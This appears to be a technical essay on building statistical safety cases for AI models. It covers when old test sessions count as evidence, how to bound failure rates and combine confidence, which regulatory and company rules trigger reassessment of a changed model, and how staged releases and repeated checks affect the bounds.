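The 43 per cent figure for Autopilot was wrong mainly because it combined different kinds of road. Tesla had counted crashes the same way with and without Autopilot, but separating the roads changed the result. The fivefold crash rate of early self-driving cars came mainly from comparing them with police records, which left out human drivers' unreported crashes. Sorting those records by road, weather or driver would not have recovered the missing crashes.

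In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes with automation engaged were serious enough to report to the police. An analyst who compared all 736 with police records of human crashes would have overstated the risk of automated driving several times over.

Analysts can sometimes check the size of such an error. Waymo's human benchmark includes a correction for unreported injury crashes, which are assumed to be 32 per cent of the total. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower. The conclusion that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on these streets therefore doesn't depend on the correction.

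The possible errors are harder to bound for FSD. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds beforehand. Koopman points out that American regulators use 30 seconds for their crash reports, and that drivers can take more than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. The most violent crashes may also be missing from Tesla's count, because they can destroy the equipment that would report them. Tesla could test how much the time limit matters by repeating its calculation with 30 seconds, but finding the unreported crashes would require other sources, such as police or insurance records.

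Splitting a record into groups can make equal risks look different if failures are missed more often in some groups than in others. Suppose two kinds of road are equally dangerous, but 15 per cent of crashes go unreported on one and 60 per cent on the other. Police records would make the second look less than half as dangerous as the first. Similarly, suppose a language model fails equally often in English and Portuguese, but a grader catches 90 per cent of the failures in English and 45 per cent in Portuguese. The model will seem to fail half as often in Portuguese, and the developer might then decide that Portuguese needs fewer tests. To avoid this, someone has to check what share of failures the grader catches in each language before comparing the failure rates.

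## Stating the choice and deciding when to reopen it

Readers can check a claimed failure rate only if they know which records the developer counted and why. The safety case should therefore explain the grouping decision in enough detail that a critic can dispute it. It should make its claim about one named deployment and argue separately for the relevance of each set of records taken from elsewhere. It should also give the bounds on the failure rate under other defensible groupings and list the findings that would defeat the argument.

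### What the developer can honestly claim

The developer in the opening example has 60,000 clean sessions and wants to release the current version with tools. Only 300 of the sessions used that combination. The safety case could present the records like this, with each bound also relying on the rows above it:

| Sessions | Why they might count | What would defeat this | Bound if they count |
|---|---|---|---|
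| 300 on the current version with tools | The tasks, users and software match the planned release | A few employees ran most of the sessions, or the grader misses failures planted as a check | 1 in 100 |
| 5,700 on the current version without tools | Tools don't make the failure more likely | The failure requires a tool | 1 in 2,000 |
| 54,000 on older versions | No update has made the failure more likely | A milder failure of the same kind became more common after an update | 1 in 20,000 |

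Writing down these reasons shows that the second is false for some failures. A model without tools can't email the wrong person or delete a file, so the 5,700 sessions without tools provide no evidence about how often the current version will do so. They may still be evidence about failures that consist only of words, such as dangerous medical advice. The developer should therefore separate the two kinds of failure and claim a bound of 1 in 2,000 only for those that consist of words, and only if reviewers accept that tools don't change the advice the model gives.

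For failures that involve tools, an honest claim might read:

> The current version, with the tools and system prompt listed here, completed 300 test sessions without a recorded failure. At 95 per cent confidence, it fails in at most 1 in 100 sessions like these. The developer has no test evidence for a lower rate.

This is a weak claim, but it might be enough for a small trial in which a person approves every email before the model sends it. The other two bounds can appear beside the claim, labelled with their assumptions, so readers can see that those assumptions lower the bound by a factor of 200.

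The developer should choose the groupings before counting failures. Otherwise it is tempting to include an old version while its record is clean, then call it irrelevant once a failure turns up. If the developer would have counted an old version's clean sessions, it has to count that version's failures too.

### Confidence in the claim and the rate inside it

The 95 per cent in the developer's claim covers only luck in sampling, not the possibility that the sessions were the wrong ones to count. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates a probability stated within a claim from the confidence someone should have in that claim. Its example is a weather forecaster who says tomorrow will be sunny and has been right 19 times out of 20, where the 95 per cent describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather.

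The two can be combined in a simple model. Suppose that, having seen the logs, the developer gives probability r to all 60,000 sessions sharing one failure rate with the planned deployment, and 1 − r to only the 300 tool sessions being relevant. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand in both cases, the probability that the true rate is above b is approximately

r × e^(−60,000b) + (1 − r) × e^(−300b)

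Setting this to 5 per cent gives the bound that the developer can state with 95 per cent confidence overall:

| Confidence r that all the sessions are relevant | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 9,400 |
| 90% | 1 in 430 |
| 80% | 1 in 220 |
| 0% | 1 in 100 |

The bound gets about 20 times worse when confidence that the old sessions are relevant falls from 95 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the doubt about relevance exceeds the 5 per cent the claim allows, so the 300 tool sessions have to reduce it to that level. Even an unlimited number of old sessions would leave the bound at 1 in 430.

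Most safety cases depend on several judgements of this kind. Barrett and colleagues use Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, which breaks a claim into smaller statements that must all be true. One way to combine the statements is to multiply their probabilities, which assumes they are independent. The other is to add up the probabilities that each is false and subtract the total from 1. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second gives a valid lower limit on the probability that all the statements are true, even if they are not independent.

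They apply both methods to one part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. That part concerns how quickly a developer could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline. It has seven elements, and an assessor would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each to be 95 per cent confident in the whole. With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 per cent in the elements, multiplication gives 17 per cent confidence in the whole, and adding up the doubts gives zero.

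### Whether such numbers help

A developer that puts numbers on its confidence can see where to work. In the table above, raising confidence in relevance from 90 to 99 per cent improves the bound by a factor of more than 40, so the developer should study what changed between versions before collecting more old sessions. Barrett and colleagues also hope that developers could use numbers to judge when they have done enough safety work, and to give executives more information than a yes or no.

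Someone has to judge the probability that old sessions are relevant, since nobody can look it up, and the result may look more precise than the judgement was. Multiplying confidences also penalises careful arguments. If an assessor replaces one vague statement held with 95 per cent confidence by five precise ones held with 97 per cent each, the combined confidence falls to 86 per cent, although the argument may be better. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust for this by hand, which brings back the subjectivity that the numbers were meant to reduce.

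Barrett and colleagues tried to make the judgements more reproducible by using language models as the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting estimates from a panel. This might make the process easier to repeat and inspect, but a panel of models can make the same mistake every time. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that these confidence figures are most useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments, and should not be trusted as a measure of confidence in the whole argument.

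That seems right for judgements of relevance. The 90 per cent row is useful even to someone who distrusts that figure, because it shows that a modest doubt is enough to ruin the claim. But writing down 99 per cent does not justify a bound of 1 in 19,000. The reasons for relevance have to persuade a reviewer on their own, as the qualitative evidence about the software did at Sizewell B.

### Doubts that are still open

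In Assurance 2.0, a defeater is a doubt that could overturn a claim. That claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported, however high their calculated confidence, until someone investigates the doubt and shows it to be wrong or the developer formally accepts the remaining risk.

This is a good reason to keep borrowed records in separate branches of the argument. If nobody knows whether the last update made failures more likely, the bound of 1 in 20,000 is no longer supported, because it relies on records from older versions. The bound of 1 in 100 is unaffected because it doesn't use those records. Neither bound is supported for wrongly deleted files if nobody knows whether the grader can recognise them.

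A developer with many open doubts has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would require the biggest changes. They rank the rest by a score:

(probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

Each term can also have a weight. In their example, one doubt has a probability of 0.75, a possible gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Another scores 0.85. The probability is about ten times as large as the gain in the first case and over twenty times in the second, so the gain hardly affects the ranking. They recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A developer could also multiply the probability by the harm that would follow, which would keep a likely but trivial doubt from outranking a serious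 but less likely one.

Some doubts concern things outside the developer's control, such as who will use the product next year. Barrett and colleagues propose treating these as a separate category, contextual doubt, and managing them partly through monitoring. They point out that monitoring for unforeseen failures is itself open to doubt.

### Starting the safety case before the release decision

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence.

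This criticism applies strongly to borrowed records. A developer can explain why an update should not affect file deletion if it documented every change to the training data, prompts and tools. If it first looks at its 54,000 old sessions a week before release, it may be unable to reconstruct what produced them, and it will be too late to record the serving software or test tools on the earlier versions.

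The comparison with aircraft is limited because the effects of retraining are harder to predict than those of changing an engine part. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such uncertain systems, and note that both fields accept qualitative arguments. Most of the evidence for a numerical claim about a language model will still have to come from tests, though design records can help show which tests are relevant.

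They also warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. The tools they recommend include a hazard log, in which an organisation tracks hazards and what it is doing about them. A developer could also log each judgement that one set of records is relevant to another, along with the person responsible and the date of the last check.

### Legal and company tests for a changed model

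Laws and company policies already contain tests for when a model has changed enough to need attention. Most were written to determine who must report or assess something, not whether an old failure count still applies. They are still useful to compare because each relies on a different sign of change.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute (the amount of calculation) used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. According to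 the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

If the original provider does the further training, the result is legally still the same model. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to it. This is sensible for regulation because it keeps duties in force through every update. This definition would be far too broad as a reference class, though, because it would group versions with very different training and failure rates.

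The EU's Code of Practice has a test that comes closer to the question of shared evidence. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, companies that sign the voluntary code can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a given systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. The developer must meet three conditions:

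- It foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

A model that passes can skip independent external evaluation, among other things. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Showing that Opus is safe could reduce the work needed for the other two. This makes sense for risks that grow with ability, but not for ordinary mistakes, because a smaller model may be less able to help design a weapon and still delete the wrong file more often.

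The choice of reference model matters too. If each version is compared with the one before it and may fail 5 per cent more often, ten updates can raise the failure rate by 63 per cent without any single update looking important. The code limits this drift by requiring a reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. It exempts models released before the code if the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks unacceptable. A safety case should compare each new version with the last one that had its own adequate tests.

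The EU has not yet settled a similar question for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on when a change to such a system is a "substantial modification". Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define the phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they apply it.

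Companies have used several triggers for reassessing a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model's capability gain over the last one assessed was equivalent to four times the compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if earlier reports no longer reasonably applied as a result.

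The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make to a device's software, how they will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

Each of these tests would miss some changes that could alter a failure rate:

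| Rule | Main test | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | Compute | Another company removes the model's refusals with a short fine-tuning run |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability and known differences in behaviour | Retraining creates a bad habit that nobody has measured |
| SB 53 | The developer's own definition of a substantial modification | An unmodified model attracts users with riskier requests |
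| Anthropic, 2024 | Capability and time | A new system prompt makes the model careless |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Compute and time | The developer adds a tool a week after the last test |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability and deployment conditions | Conversations slowly become longer |
| FDA plan | Listed changes and intended use | A hospital's patients change while the software stays the same |

The FDA's approach is the best one for a safety case to follow because it connects each kind of change to a test. A language model developer could list the updates it may release without a new estimate, the check each must pass, and the result that would cancel this permission. It would need a separate list for each serious failure, since a change in writing style might matter a lot for medical advice but not for deleted files.

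### What should trigger a new estimate

The Code of Practice requires developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report. Other triggers for an update include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model answers, changes in how the model is used, and evidence that the original tests did not represent real conditions. Developers must finish the new assessment before releasing a deliberate change.

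Serious incidents and near misses are also triggers, including those that involve a similar model. Including similar models is right when the estimate borrows evidence from them. If the developer relied on an older version's clean record, and that version then deletes a customer's files, the new version's estimate has to change too.

Some triggers can be exact. Suppose the safety case claims a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a class of demands has had n clean tests. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, the claim holds at 95 per cent confidence until the class's share of use exceeds

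n × 0.001 / 3

In the earlier example of a chatbot for Brazilian schools, the developer had run 600 tests in Portuguese and 30 of long conversations, all without a failure. The tests would no longer support the bound if Portuguese exceeded 20 per cent of use or long conversations exceeded 1 per cent. The developer can calculate these limits before launch and set its monitoring software to report when either share approaches its limit.

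The developer needs a trigger for reopening the choice when the serving software changes, even if it expects the change to have no effect. Replaying a fixed set of conversations before and after the change is an easy way to check for the more common failures. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the developer should treat the new software as a new deployment until it finds the cause.

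### Staged release as a source of evidence

A staged release lets the developer collect sessions from the deployment it wants to judge. The Code of Practice lists staged release among its examples of safety measures, and suggests that developers might start with vetted users and expand access based on what monitoring finds.

The developer with 300 clean tool sessions could run each stage for as many sessions as it has already recorded. After n clean sessions the bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so if the true rate were at the bound, the next n sessions would include about three failures. If they include none, the bound halves. Seven stages without a failure would bring the record to 38,400 sessions and the bound to about 1 in 13,000. The risk of three failures per stage might be acceptable for misdirected emails, but for help with a biological weapon the developer would need other evidence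 before the first stage.

These sessions are relevant only if the early users resemble the later ones. Vetted users and volunteers may be more careful than the public, or more adventurous. Offering access to a random sample of the intended users reduces the problem, although those who accept may still differ from those who don't. The developer also has to keep the model, prompt and tools the same from stage to stage, or justify counting the earlier sessions. If a person approves every action during the trial, the results alone can't justify removing the approver, just as Tesla's supervised miles alone can't justify driverless cars.

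### Looking at the results more than once

A staged release means checking the record repeatedly. While the record is clean, this doesn't make the developer's bound of 3/n less reliable. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The bound becomes false only after 3,000 sessions, and the chance that the record is still clean by then is 5 per cent, however often the developer checks it.

The problem begins when a failure occurs and the developer extends the test to compensate. With one failure, an ordinary 95 per cent bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,750 sessions, and with two it requires 6,300. Each of these tests would be valid if the developer had planned only that one. A developer who keeps extending the test gets several chances to pass:

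| Sessions so far | Failures allowed | Chance that a system failing 1 time in 1,000 has passed by now |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 8% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 9% |
| 7,750 | 3 | 11% |
| 9,150 | 4 | 12% |

After five looks, the chance of wrongly accepting the system is more than double the stated 5 per cent. The simplest correction is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the 5 per cent among them. With five looks at 1 per cent each, the first requires about 4,600 clean sessions instead of 3,000. If the developer doesn't know how many looks there will be, it can allow 2.5 per cent for the first and halve the allowance each time, so the total stays below 5 per cent. Li and colleagues' method also limits the overall chance of wrong acceptance, whenever the developer stops.

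Alarms after release need a similar correction. A weekly check with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and staff may learn to ignore it. Suppose a service has 100,000 sessions a week and normally fails in 1 of every 10,000, or about 10 times a week. An alarm that goes off at 20 failures in a week has about a 16 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. If the failure rate doubles, the alarm will typically go off within about two weeks.

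For a failure that normally happens once in a million sessions, the same service would average about 5 cases a year, or about 10 if the rate doubled. Detecting the change by counting cases would take many months, and the developer would probably have updated the model several times by then. For failures this rare, the developer has to reopen the estimate whenever it makes or notices a change that could cause them, without waiting for the count to rise.
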